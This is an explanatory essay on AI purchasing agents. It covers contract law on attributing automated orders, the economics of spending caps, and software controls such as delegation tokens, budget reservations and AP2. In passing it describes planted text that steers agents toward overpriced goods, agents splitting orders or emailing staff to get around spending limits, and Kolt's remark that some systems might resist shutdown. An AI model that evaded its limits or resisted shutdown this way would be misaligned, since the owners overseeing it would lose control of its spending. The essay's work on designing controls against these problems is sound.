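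A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it. Kern had no case studies of national adoption and expected enactment to take time. In May 2026, the drafters of a set of European contract terms also expected it to take time. Neither Kern nor the drafters name a country that has enacted the law. By contrast, Kern counts 86 countries that have adopted all or part of UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, and 20 that have ratified its later convention on electronic communications. Kern suggests that businesses can meanwhile write the new rules into their contracts.

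### Whose knowledge counts when software trades with software?

A defense that depends on what the seller knew is hard to apply when the seller is automated, because perhaps no one there looked at the order. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded with software that set prices automatically. B2C2's programmer had given the software a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, to use when the exchange had too few offers to calculate a normal price. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update all the systems that relied on them, and most of the usual offers disappeared. The exchange's software then closed the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money. It bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the going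 rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms described completed trades as irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had made a mistake. According to *Agentic commerce*, an analysis by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, Quoine wanted the court to treat the algorithm as more than a tool, so that its knowledge would count as its user's. The majority looked instead at what the programmer knew, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone mistaken would accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit that mistake. He did not, so the trades stood and Quoine was liable for reversing them. The majority also thought the customers were mistaken about market conditions, not about the terms of the trades.

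Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades, and he thought it would have been obvious that something had gone badly wrong. This approach helps when nobody is watching the software, because a programmer can't foresee every malfunction, but anyone can recognize afterward that a price was 250 times too high. But a trader would not know whether a sale was final until somebody had examined it.

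The decision gives limited guidance on AI agents because both sides' software followed fixed rules. The trial judge compared such programs to a kitchen blender that replaces mixing by hand. The firm's agent, by contrast, chose substitute toner without a rule telling it to. But the seller's checkout may be as simple as B2C2's software, and the result under the majority's approach would then depend on what the person who set it up knew. That person would have had no reason to think that a $620 order for office supplies could only come from a malfunctioning agent. The answer would differ if a seller listed a $450 stapler that no human would buy, hoping that AI agents would.

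*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) involved a seller's software instead of a buyer's. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot told him he could book at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

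Gilbert + Tobin reports that the airline defended itself by arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A civil tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, for which the airline was responsible. The chatbot had linked to another page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded CA$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

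The tribunal found that Air Canada had negligently given false information. It did not find that the chatbot had made a contract, and small-claims decisions of this kind do not bind other courts. The case therefore does not prove that companies are bound by what their AI says, though it is often cited for that. It is better evidence that a company cannot avoid responsibility by treating its software as a separate person. It also suggests that a limit may fail to protect a company even when the customer could have found it with one click. A $500 limit on a settings page that only the firm can open would be an even weaker defense.

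### European proposals

Consumers are less able than businesses to test an agent or negotiate with a seller, so a rule that suits a business buying office supplies might be harsh on a household. In April 2025, the European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for law reform, adopted the *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*. Like UNCITRAL, the institute treats the assistant as a tool and attributes its actions to the person using it.

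The exception, Article 22, limits attribution to the consumer when the assistant deviates from reasonable expectations, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025). The institute presents this as protection against malfunction or overreach. UNCITRAL's Article 8, with its two parts read together, requires a condition about what the seller knew, but the institute's description includes none. Without that condition, a consumer could rely on a spending limit the seller never saw if the limit helped show that the purchase was contrary to reasonable expectations.

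That is good for the consumer but hard on an innocent seller. At the institute's webinar, the law professor Sophia Tang questioned whether the rules are fair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. She also doubted that treating the assistant as a tool departs from agency theory, since the rules have several agent-like features. Her second point is persuasive, because an exception for reasonable expectations requires a court to examine the assistant's task and how far it strayed from it, which is close to asking what a clerk was authorized to do.

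These rules are proposals too. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) finds that current EU consumer law offers little guidance on who bears the loss when an agent exceeds a spending limit. It may even be unclear whether the consumer has made a contract. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, a consumer must explicitly acknowledge the obligation to pay, normally by clicking a button labeled for that purpose, and is not bound if the trader doesn't provide for this. Busch, who helped write the institute's rules, thinks it is unsettled whether an AI agent can give that acknowledgment.

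Busch wanted the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act to set clear rules on the validity of contracts made through AI agents. The European Commission proposed the act on November 11, 2026. Chargeflow, a company that handles payment disputes for merchants, says in its guide *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) that the act would let consumers decide which purchases need their confirmation but leave the validity of contracts to national law.

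Businesses could settle the matter between themselves by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains terms that two companies could add to a supply agreement or that a marketplace could require its users to accept. The draft, dated May 28, 2026, follows the UNCITRAL Model Law, and the European Law Institute has not yet approved it.

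Under the basic term, each party bears the legal effects of what its own system does. The drafters then offer several ways to exclude an "unexpected outcome", and three definitions of it:

- an action outside the parameters or purposes set out in the contract;
- an action that the parties could not reasonably expect, given the kind of system and its purposes;
- an action that deviates from the parameters or objectives the user set in accordance with the contract.

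The effect of a private limit depends on which definition applies. Under the first, a $500 limit counts if it is in the supply agreement, where the seller can read it. Under the third, it may count even if it exists only in the firm's settings, although the seller could argue from the words "in accordance with the contract" that the setting must reflect something both sides agreed.

The procedure for objecting also matters. In one version, an unexpected outcome does not bind the user. Two others require prompt notice to the seller, and under one of these, a user who delays remains bound. In another, the user notifies the seller and the two review the order together. They may agree that it should not count, but the draft does not specify what happens if the seller refuses, so it would be of little use to a firm in that situation.

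A separate term requires each party to make its system's settings match the contract. If the supply agreement caps orders at $500 and the firm never enters the cap in the software, a $620 order is an unexpected outcome under the first definition, but the firm has also breached the settings term. It might not be bound by the order and still have to compensate the seller for the loss.

### The $620 order and the unwanted toner

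The table applies these rules to an ordinary seller who received a normal-looking order and did not know about the firm's limit or preferences. It applies the consumer rules as if a household had placed the same orders.

| Rule | The $620 order | The $480 toner order |
|---|---|---|
| UETA | Binds, unless the law of mistake gives a defense | Binds, with a weaker argument for mistake |
| Model Law, Article 7 only | Attributed to the firm; any defense comes from other law | Same |
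| Model Law with Article 8 | Binds, because the seller had no reason to know it was unexpected | Binds, for the same reason |
| ELI consumer rules | May not bind, if exceeding the limit was contrary to reasonable expectations | Probably binds, unless the substitution was very surprising |
| ELI draft business terms | Depends on the definition and on whether the limit is in the contract | Probably binds, unless the contract or settings rule out substitutes |

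For the $620 order, mostly the same facts would help the firm as under apparent authority, such as a letter to sellers about the limit. A limit sent with the order would probably count even if the checkout ignored it, because a seller who asks for that information can reasonably be expected to use it.

The toner purchase is harder to challenge because a firm that leaves an agent free to choose can reasonably expect it to choose badly now and then. During the drafting of Article 8, negotiators described an unexpected action as one where the party would not have made the contract at all, or only on fundamentally different terms. The firm needed toner and would have bought another brand with slower delivery. Paying extra for a substitute is probably not a fundamental difference. If the agent had bought toner for a printer the firm does not own, the firm would have a better argument that it did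 not expect the purchase, but it would still have to show that the seller should have known this.

Planted text on a product page would sometimes make the seller's knowledge easier to prove. If the seller wrote the text to steer AI agents toward an overpriced case of paper, it knew that buyers would not expect the result, and both conditions of Article 8 would probably be met. If an outsider posted the text in a customer review, the seller may not have known about it, and the order would then bind the firm unless the seller should have noticed the problem.

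Contract terms could serve the firm better than any of the default rules, but a small office buying from a dozen websites usually accepts the sellers' terms. Kern warns that less experienced businesses may struggle to negotiate attribution clauses and suggests that international organizations provide model contracts for them. Until model contracts are in common use, a seller or marketplace is more likely than the firm to write the clause, and the simplest clause would make every order from the firm's account binding.

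## When is a limited permission better than a plain yes or no?

A $500 limit that sellers never see does little for the firm once an order has gone out. It is more useful beforehand, when it determines which orders the agent can place. Economists have studied how to set such limits since 1977, when Bengt Holmström posed what they now call the delegation problem. A principal relies on an agent who knows more than she does but wants something slightly different. She can't reward or fine the agent according to how each decision turns out, so she can only choose which decisions to allow. Amador and Bagwell (2013) explain in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps* that flexibility puts the agent's knowledge to use but also gives him room to act on his own preferences.

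### A worked example

Suppose the right amount to spend on an order, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for $1,000. It might be $50 for pens or $950 for a printer. The agent knows θ but the principal doesn't, and the agent always prefers to spend b more than θ. The principal's loss is the square of the gap between the amount spent and θ, so a $200 error in either direction is four times as bad for her as a $100 error. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) notes that much of the research uses this case.

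A principal who refuses to delegate still has to buy the supplies. Without knowing θ, she does best to spend 1/2 every time, and her average loss is 1/12. If she allows everything, the agent spends θ + b, so every order is off by b and her loss is b². With only these two options, she should delegate when b² is below 1/12, or b is below about 0.289.

Now let her set a cap, c. The agent spends θ + b when that is no more than c, and spends c when it is more. The cap therefore affects only the orders for which θ is above c − b, and on all of those the agent spends the same amount. The best single amount for a group of orders is the average of the right amounts in the group. Here they run evenly from c − b to 1, so their average is (1 + c − b)/2. Setting c equal to that average gives:

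c = 1 − b

The same answer comes from writing out the expected loss, L, for any cap between b and 1:

L = b²(c − b) + b³/3 + (1 − c)³/3

The first term comes from the orders below the cap, which make up a share c − b of the total and are each off by b. The other two come from adding up (c − θ)² over the remaining orders. As c rises, L changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. At that cap, the loss is b² − (4/3)b³, for b up to 1/2.

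| Agent's overspend, b | Loss if she refuses | Loss with full freedom | Best cap | Loss with best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

At b = 0.3, a principal who can only say yes or no will refuse, because her loss is 0.090 if she delegates and 0.083 if she buys for herself. If she can set a cap of 0.7, she will delegate, and her loss falls to 0.054. The square root of each loss is the typical error in thousands of dollars. That error is $300 when an agent that overspends by $300 has full freedom, $289 when the principal buys for herself, and $232 when the agent has a $700 cap.

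The cap helps most when the agent is moderately unreliable. At b = 0.1, it barely improves on a plain yes. At b = 0.5, it has no benefit, because without the cap the agent would spend at least 0.5 even when the firm needs nothing. With the cap, it therefore spends exactly 0.5 every time, as the principal would have done.

The rule also gives a rough check on the small firm's limit. The best limit is the highest amount that could be right, minus the agent's usual overspend. So $500 would be the right limit if useful orders cost up to $700 and the agent usually overspent by $200.

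### Other shapes of permission

Holmström proved that a range with a cap is the best possible permission in this example. Ball and Gao report that Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, let the agent's bias vary with the facts and found that a range is still best if the bias does not vary much, but that otherwise the principal should allow just two amounts. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, extended the analysis to other biases and other distributions of the right amount, and found that a range is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Kleiner (2022), in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, notes that economists use such results to explain managers' spending caps, regulators' price ceilings and the maximum tariffs in trade agreements.

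Sometimes the principal should refuse permission even though she could set a cap. In an earlier paper, *Relational Delegation* (2004), Alonso and Matouschek consider cases in which small needs are much more common than large ones. Allowing a range of amounts then improves decisions on a few large orders but lets the agent overspend on many small ones. If the agent's bias is big enough, the principal does better to ignore his advice and choose one amount herself. For example, an office that nearly always needs $30 of pens might be better off with a standing order than with an agent.

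The same paper finds that full freedom is never best when the agent has a bias, and that a principal who can't be trusted to respect her own rule should offer a short menu of fixed choices. In its example, a dean lets a department hire either two junior professors or one senior professor, but not three juniors. Software makes it less of a problem that a principal might not respect her own rule, because a payment setting applies to every order until someone changes it.

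*The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) points out that a range fails completely if the agent's goal leads it to the same choice whatever the facts are. Software built to earn the highest possible commission would spend $500 under a $500 cap, whether the office had run out of toner or had plenty. The principal learns nothing from its choice. She does better if the agent proposes one purchase and she can veto it.

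Planted text on a product page creates a similar problem. Whoever wrote it wants the highest price the agent will pay, whether or not the firm needs the goods, so someone who knows the limit will charge $499 for the case of paper. A yes or no on that order is then more useful than any range. But a veto works only if the person using it can recognize a bad proposal. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) warns that an AI system that selects the options can gain real authority even where managers still sign off.

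Ball and Gao find that it can help to forbid choices in the middle of the range. Their agent has to work to discover the facts, and may not bother if a safe, average choice is available. Forbidding that choice leaves him worse off if he stays uninformed. A firm could similarly forbid its agent to place the usual toner order without checking the cupboard. With software, though, the firm can require the stock check directly, so it doesn't need to make ignorance unpleasant.

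### Why payment and punishment may not work

The delegation problem assumes that bonuses and fines are unavailable. That is often unrealistic for a human clerk, whom the firm could pay a share of any savings or dismiss for wasting money, but it is more realistic for an AI agent. In *Governing AI Agents*, a law review article that draws on agency law and the economics of delegation, Kolt (2026) argues that the usual ways of controlling agents may work poorly on software.

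Incentives such as profit sharing rely on the agent's self-interest. An AI agent does not by default value money, so a share of the savings gives it no reason to look for a cheaper stapler. A developer could perhaps make the agent care about its own resources, but Kolt warns that this might create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve, since the agent could then gain at its user's expense.

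Incentives may also address the wrong problem. The usual worry with people is motivation, as when a chief executive puts personal gain ahead of the shareholders, but AI agents often fail because they lack competence. Kolt gives the example of a customer service agent that gives wrong information about company policy because it meets an unfamiliar situation, an error that a bonus would not have prevented.

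Monitoring can identify a problem but doesn't prevent it. Even human agents can be hard to monitor, because principals often hire them for skills the principals lack. AI agents can also act faster and in greater numbers than people can follow, and in ways that are hard to predict. Using other AI systems to watch them may help, but Kolt notes that those systems can fail in the same ways.

Enforcement normally means ending the relationship, imposing a penalty or damaging the agent's reputation. Like Desai and Riedl, Kolt doubts that legal penalties would deter software. Shutting an agent down may be expensive if important work depends on it, and Kolt adds that some systems might resist.

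This is less worrying for office supplies than for many other tasks. The owner can read a few invoices a month and can turn the agent off without losing much. Penalties can also influence the provider, which does care about money and its reputation, and Kolt's proposals include liability. But the owner reads the invoice for the $480 toner after the money is spent, and a fine on the provider comes later still. Before the purchase, the firm's most dependable control is the set of actions it allows the agent to take.

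Kolt's argument is also a reason to think that software needs more explicit limits than a clerk does. Because a clerk owes a duty of loyalty, the principal doesn't have to list every disloyal act in advance. Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform. The instruction does not specify which platform to use, what deals to make or how to treat customers, and neither would a $100,000 cap. Kolt thinks developers might train agents to be less sure of what their users want, which would make them more likely to ask.

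### Mistakes that a cap does not catch

If the main problem is competence, the worked example is a poor model of it, because it assumes that the agent always knows the right amount to spend and always overspends by a fixed sum that the principal knows. These assumptions could roughly fit an agent whose provider favors expensive sellers, as in Riedl and Desai's example of a platform's deal with a seller. But *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) calls it unrealistic to assume that people know an AI system's bias.

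A cap corrects a steady tendency to overspend, but it does little about occasional confusion, because most confused orders are for ordinary amounts. Suppose the agent in the example now has no bias and spends exactly the right amount on nine orders out of ten, but on the tenth it gets confused and spends a random amount between 0 and 1. With full freedom, the average loss is one tenth of 1/6, or about 0.0167. The best cap is now about 0.91, and it reduces the loss to about 0.0165, an improvement of less than 1 percent. At b = 0.3, by contrast, the best cap cut the loss from full freedom by 40 percent.

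A purchase can be a mistake even at a fair price, for example if the agent buys toner for the wrong printer. A $500 cap also wouldn't block the $480 substitute, even though its price is too high.

Errors also vary from task to task. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), V is the AI's error on a task and q is the user's tolerance for error. Delegating the task is worth 1 − V/q and not using the AI is worth 0, so a user who knew V would delegate whenever it was no more than q. Suppose the tolerance is 0.04, and the error is 0.01 for printer paper and 0.08 for toner. Delegating is then worth 0.75 for paper and −1 for toner, so the firm should let the agent buy paper but not toner. A single dollar cap covering both would treat them the same.

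Users don't know V for each task. The paper describes a cautious rule that uses a high estimate of the error instead of the best estimate. If the firm's best estimate for envelopes is 0.03 but the error could plausibly be 0.05, the firm keeps buying envelopes itself, even though delegating the task would probably be worthwhile. It then collects no evidence on how well the agent buys envelopes, so it may never learn that its caution was unnecessary.

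Herrmann and colleagues reach a related conclusion from a more general model, in which the principal is unsure of both the agent's beliefs and its values. She needs near-perfect agreement with the agent to be willing to hand over every possible decision, but much less to hand over only one kind.

They illustrate this with bets on whether it will rain. The principal puts the chance of rain at 50 percent. The agent will put it at either 60 or 40 percent, but she believes the agent is too timid, and that 60 means certain rain and 40 means none. If a bet costs 90 cents and pays $1 for rain, the agent will turn it down even when its estimate is 60 percent, although she would want to accept if she knew that estimate. Yet whatever the bet costs, she never does worse by letting the agent decide than by deciding without its information. This is an argument for limiting permission by type of task,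 since an owner can trust an agent to buy paper and toner without trusting it with everything.

According to the same paper, an agent with greater abilities may face different decisions than a person would, which complicates any comparison with the owner's own shopping. An owner who orders from a catalog never encounters text written to mislead AI agents, but an agent that searches dozens of sites might. The agent may find better prices and still do worse overall. Limiting the agent to approved sellers reduces the risk of it being misled but doesn't remove it.

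The worked example also judges a permission by its average loss. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) contrasts this with a research tradition based on the result a principal can guarantee. The difference matters when the agent might be hostile. In *Friend or Foe* (2025), a designer doesn't know whether an AI will try to help or harm, and bounds the damage by limiting both its information and its discretion. An ordinary shopping agent could do either, depending on whether it has just read planted text. A spending cap limits what the firm can lose on one order, but not what the agent could reveal if it had access to the firm's bank statements.

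### The case for a plain yes or no

A binary rule is easier for outsiders to understand, because a seller only has to know that the firm's software may buy. Under the firm's actual grant, the seller would also have to know the price limit, the approved sellers, what counts as an office supply and how much the firm has already spent that month. The German Prokura gives sellers the simpler kind of rule.

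But a limit can work without the seller's knowledge. If the card refuses anything over $500, the $620 order fails at the checkout and no contract is formed. The seller's ignorance matters when the control fails or when the limit exists only in the agent's instructions. In those cases a binary rule would help the seller more than the firm, because a firm that had given unlimited permission could not argue that the agent exceeded a limit.

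Binary rules are also easier to check. If the firm forbids all purchases, any charge from the agent proves a breach. Checking the firm's limits requires a record of earlier orders and answers to questions the grant leaves open, such as what counts as an office supply. But software can add up prices reliably, so vague item categories are little reason to give up a price limit. The firm could replace the vague category with a list of products.

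Another worry is that the owner may widen a limit gradually. After the limit blocks a $560 chair, the owner may raise it to $600, then to $800 for a desk, until the agent has far more freedom than anyone would have agreed to at the start. A ban can't be loosened in such small steps, but an owner who finds it inconvenient may replace it with unlimited permission. In the worked example, a principal without a cap moves from no delegation to full freedom as soon as b drops below 0.289.

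Widening a permission can also be sensible. A firm that starts with $100 orders of paper learns something about the agent before risking more. In the jagged-intelligence model, a cautious user who doesn't delegate can't learn this. But it is dangerous to raise a limit because it was annoying, without evidence that the agent can handle larger orders. An owner could guard against this by letting every increase expire after a month.

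The case for a ban is strongest when an action can't be undone. The squared loss in the worked example treats overspending and underspending alike and is capped. That is reasonable for toner, which the firm can often return, but not for wiring money to a stranger or signing a five-year lease on a copier. An owner may sensibly forbid these even if the agent would usually get them right, because one bad lease could cost more than years of convenient shopping are worth.

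A price limit is a poor substitute for such a ban, because the copier lease might cost only $90 a month, and a $5 order can come with terms that waive legal claims. But a firm can ban leases and still let its agent buy paper up to $500. The weakness of price limits is therefore a reason to include some absolute bans in a graded permission, but it doesn't show that the whole permission should be binary.

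### The case for limits, and the ways around them

Security engineers have long followed the rule of least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its task requires. An agent that buys paper doesn't need a card with a $10,000 limit. If planted text takes over the firm's agent, a working monthly control keeps the loss to $2,000 or less, while under a plain permission to buy, the loss could reach the card's limit. The rule doesn't require knowing why the agent might go wrong, which is an advantage over the worked example.

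Limits also make delegation worthwhile in cases where a cautious owner would otherwise refuse. In the worked example, this happens when b is between 0.289 and 0.5. Herrmann and colleagues' result supports the same conclusion even when the bias is unknown, though their argument supports limiting the kind of task more than limiting the amount.

An agent can get around a limit on each order by splitting a large order into smaller ones. A plain ban on buying doesn't have this problem. The usual fix is to add a limit on total spending, like the firm's $2,000 a month, so that splitting an order doesn't increase the amount the firm can lose.

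Kleiner's model gives another reason to fix a total. Suppose the agent makes two separate purchases and is biased toward overspending on each by the same amount. If the principal fixes the total and lets the agent divide it, spending more on one purchase means spending less on the other, so the biases cancel out and the agent divides the money exactly as the principal would want.

In the units of the worked example, fixing the total for two orders at 1 gives an average loss per order of 1/24, or about 0.042, whatever the bias. Separate caps give a larger loss, 0.054, when the bias b is 0.3. Fixing the total also helps when b is 0.5 or more, when separate caps do not. Kleiner shows that for smaller biases the best rule is more complicated than a cap on the sum, so a monthly budget is a good approximation but not the best design.

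The result depends on the agent having the same bias in both purchases. If its provider earned commission on toner but not on paper, a fixed total would let it buy too much toner and too little paper. A fixed total also doesn't help an owner who set the $500 limit because they wanted to look at every large purchase.

Firms may therefore want both a budget and a limit on each purchase. *Optimal Design of Internal Capital Markets* (Malenko, 2011) models a manager who likes to expand her division and finds investment projects, each of which headquarters can audit at a cost. Under certain conditions, the best arrangement gives her a spending account that grows over time and lets her use it for any project below a set size. The small firm's monthly budget and $500 limit have much the same structure.

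People also commonly complain that thresholds are abrupt, since nothing important changes between $499 and $501. Kleiner points out that even the best cap will sometimes block spending that both the principal and the agent want, such as when the cap is $700 and the right amount is $900. She keeps the cap because the agent would too often spend up to a higher one, including on orders where $700 was already too much.

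*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) contrasts simply allowing or forbidding each proposal with models that make a limit less abrupt by attaching a penalty to certain choices. Amador and Bagwell let an agent take exceptional actions after completing a wasteful administrative procedure, but they identify conditions under which a simple cap is best and nobody should use the procedure. It would also work badly on software, because filling in a long form doesn't burden a program as it does a clerk. Sending orders just above the limit to the owner is more practical, although it takes up the owner's time. A binary rule is hardly less abrupt than a limit, because it treats a $5 box of pens and a $5,000 server alike.

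A limit might also become a target, with the agent spending $500 because it is allowed to. Trade agreements suggest that this isn't inevitable. Members of the World Trade Organization promise not to raise tariffs above agreed maximums, and Amador and Bagwell note that many charge less. In their model, governments reach the maximum only when political pressure is high. Similarly, an agent that responds to what the office needs would often spend less than its limit. If nearly every order comes in just under $500, the owner has good reason to suspect that the agent isn't responding to those needs.

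The hardest objection is that actions can be harmless separately but harmful together. Kolt cites the possibility that an agent allowed to send email could use it to persuade a person to do something the agent isn't allowed to do. The firm's agent can't buy a $700 desk, but it could email the office manager that the owner wants one, and the manager might buy it with another card. The email and the purchase could each be within the rules. A limit on the agent's total spending wouldn't catch this, because the agent would have spent nothing.

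Binary permissions don't solve the problem either. An agent that may send email but not buy can still ask staff with access to a card to buy for it. The firm could ban the agent from sending email, but then the agent couldn't ask a seller about a late delivery. A narrower rule would let the agent email listed sellers but not those staff. That blocks this route, though a listed seller might still ship the desk on account after getting an email that the payment software doesn't recognize as an order.

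## How does software keep an agent inside a limited permission?

Software enforces a graded permission through yes-or-no checks on individual actions, and the small firm's order goes through only if it passes every check. How well this works depends on where the checks run, what information they use and whether they account for other orders in progress.

A check on an agent's spending has to run in ordinary code outside the AI model, at a point that every purchase must pass. Writing "spend no more than $500" in the agent's instructions doesn't add a check, because the model would be both the buyer and the only thing applying the rule. Planted text that misled the model about a product could also mislead it about the limit.

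The right place to check an agent's actions can be hard to find. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys recent systems that try to control what agents do. Some check each of the agent's tool calls. Others intercept the web requests its browser sends, which can catch actions that checks on tool calls miss. If the firm enforced its $500 limit only in a purchasing tool, the agent could still open a seller's website and pay with a card saved there. A limit on the card itself would cover both routes.

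### Scopes and delegation credentials

Many online services control outside software through OAuth, the standard behind requests such as "Allow this app to see your calendar?" *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes how it works. The account holder agrees to a request, and an authorization server issues a token, a digital pass that the app shows to the service. The token records what the app may do (its scope) and for how long. The app never needs the account holder's password.

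Scopes are usually binary permissions. One scope might let the agent read a seller's catalog and another let it place orders, but a scope for placing orders doesn't normally include a price limit. Ibrahim and Li also point out that a token's contents don't change after the server issues it, while an agent may come up with actions that nobody listed. They think it is more practical to limit which resources an agent can reach than to list its actions. The firm can decide which card and seller accounts its agent may use, even if it can't list every web page the agent might open.

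An ordinary token may also fail to show whether a request comes from the owner or from software acting for the owner. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, by South and colleagues, proposes three credentials to solve this. One identifies the user, another the agent, and a delegation token links the two and sets out what the agent may do and for how long. A seller could then confirm that the firm had delegated authority to this particular agent, and refuse an order that the token doesn't allow.

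A genuine credential can allow more than the user approved, because limits get lost when a system turns the user's decision into a credential. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system records this decision correctly but issues a credential that grants permission to send mail without specifying the document or the recipient. The mail service finds the credential valid and would deliver any document to anyone.

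Zhou and Zhang state the requirement formally. In a simplified version, P is the set of actions the user approved, and C is the set that the credentials and checks allow. The system preserves the user's limits if C ⊆ P, meaning it allows nothing the user didn't approve. If a firm approves orders up to $500 but gives its agent a card with a $10,000 limit, a $620 order is in C but not in P. A check that refused everything over $450 would meet the requirement, but it would also refuse approved orders between $450 and $500.

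### Passing permission to another agent

An agent may hand part of a job to another agent. The firm's agent might ask a specialist agent to buy up to $200 of toner from one seller. Under the rule of attenuation, an agent can pass on part of its permission but never more than it holds. The specialist could therefore let a third agent spend $150 but not $300, and couldn't add a seller.

Cryptography can enforce the limit. Zhou and Zhang mention a system that uses macaroons, tokens to which any holder can add restrictions. Each added restriction changes the token's cryptographic seal in a way that later holders can't reverse, so anyone who deletes the $200 limit makes the token invalid. The limit itself can still be set too high. In some systems an AI model chooses the scope by matching it to the task, and if the model gives the toner agent $500 when $200 would do, the token enforces the $500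 limit.

Ibrahim and Li consider OAuth poorly suited to long chains of agents, because each new agent may need another token nested inside the last. They propose treating a delegation more like a contract, with conditions that the system checks each time the agent acts. A delegation might expire after 10 seconds, or apply only while the agent runs on secure hardware. Their framework adds these conditions to an organization's existing access rules without rewriting those rules. An employee's AI assistant could then use her access to documents, but only while the delegation is in force.

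### Expiry and revocation

The simplest way to end a permission is to let it expire. A token that lasts an hour limits how long a thief or a misled agent can use it. An owner who wants to end the permission sooner has to revoke the token, because it still works after the owner tells the agent to stop.

A signature proves who issued a credential, but it can't show whether the issuer has since withdrawn it. Whoever checks an order therefore needs current information about revocations. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, propose a rule for how current it must be. They are executives of ChainIT, a company that makes identity and payment software. In their design, a checker may rely on a saved copy of the revocation records if:

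current time − time of the copy ≤ the shorter of two limits

A checker can rely on a saved copy of a permission until the copy reaches the shorter of two age limits, one based on the transaction's risk and the other on the organization's policy. Suppose the shorter limit is 10 minutes and the owner revokes the permission at 2:00. A checker with a copy from 1:55 could still accept an order until 2:05. The design allows this delay for small payments to known suppliers but requires a live check for a new payee, a changed bank account or an irreversible payment.

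Chains of authorization complicate revocation. Zhou and Zhang describe a system in which an agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent line of authorization remains. If the owner and the office manager have each authorized the purchasing agent, it can keep buying after the owner withdraws authorization. This suits a shared service, but it could surprise an owner who expected the withdrawal to stop all purchases.

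Revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel orders the agent has already submitted. The firm needs the seller's cooperation to stop those.

### Why running totals matter

Neither attenuation nor a limit on each order caps total spending. Suppose the firm's agent has already spent $1,440 this month, and two new orders for $480 each arrive at the same moment. Each check adds $480 to the $1,440 and gets $1,920, which is under the $2,000 limit. Both orders pass, and the firm has spent $2,400. Ten such orders checked together would also all pass, bringing the total to $6,240.

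This can happen without an attacker. Agents often run several tasks at once, and they may repeat a request that seems to have failed. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who wants one item and an agent that passes the job to two other agents, each allowed to buy one. Both do so, and the user gets two items even though neither agent exceeded its limit.

Blackburn and colleagues' remedy is to reserve the money before anyone approves the payment. In their design, the agent only proposes a payment. The system writes the proposal in a fixed format and computes a digest, a short code that changes if anyone alters the payee, the amount or another detail. It then checks the organization's rules, confirms that the permission is still in force and reserves the amount before seeking any human approval the rules require. If the payment still passes, the system issues a single-use credential that lasts for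 seconds or minutes and works only for that digest. The payment system recomputes the digest before it sends the money.

The reservation keeps the total from reaching $2,400 because the system checks the remaining budget and sets the money aside in one indivisible step. The first $480 order raises the committed total to $1,920, and the second fails because only $80 is left. In a larger example from Blackburn and colleagues, two $4,000 payments arrive together when an agent has $5,000 left for the month, and the system accepts one and refuses the other.

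*Provable Authority* describes a design and reports no tests of it, though Zhou and Zhang call the reservation step a well-established technique in other kinds of distributed software. While an order waits for the owner's approval, the $480 reserved for it can't be spent on anything else, so one unanswered request on a Friday could block other purchases all weekend. Every order also has to be checked against the same record, because an agent with two cards that each kept their own total could spend $2,000 on each.

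A request that times out is harder to handle, because the agent doesn't know whether the seller received it. If the system releases the $480 and the agent tries again, the firm may pay twice. Blackburn and colleagues require the system to find out what happened before it submits anything new. Many services also give each order an identifier that stays the same when a program repeats the request, so the seller can recognize a duplicate. Zhou and Zhang warn that this works less well with AI agents. After a timeout, an agent may split the order or use another tool, and the new request will not carry the old identifier.

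### A purchase under AP2

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an open standard for purchases by AI agents, and released version 0.2 in April 2026. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every AI model involved in a purchase as a potential attacker. AP2 protects purchases through signed mandates and checks outside the shopping agent.

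A purchase involves the agent, the merchant, the merchant's payment processor and a credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds the user's card. The user approves purchases on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code. AP2's technical specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires all the checks to run in ordinary code, even if a merchant uses an AI model to talk to customers.

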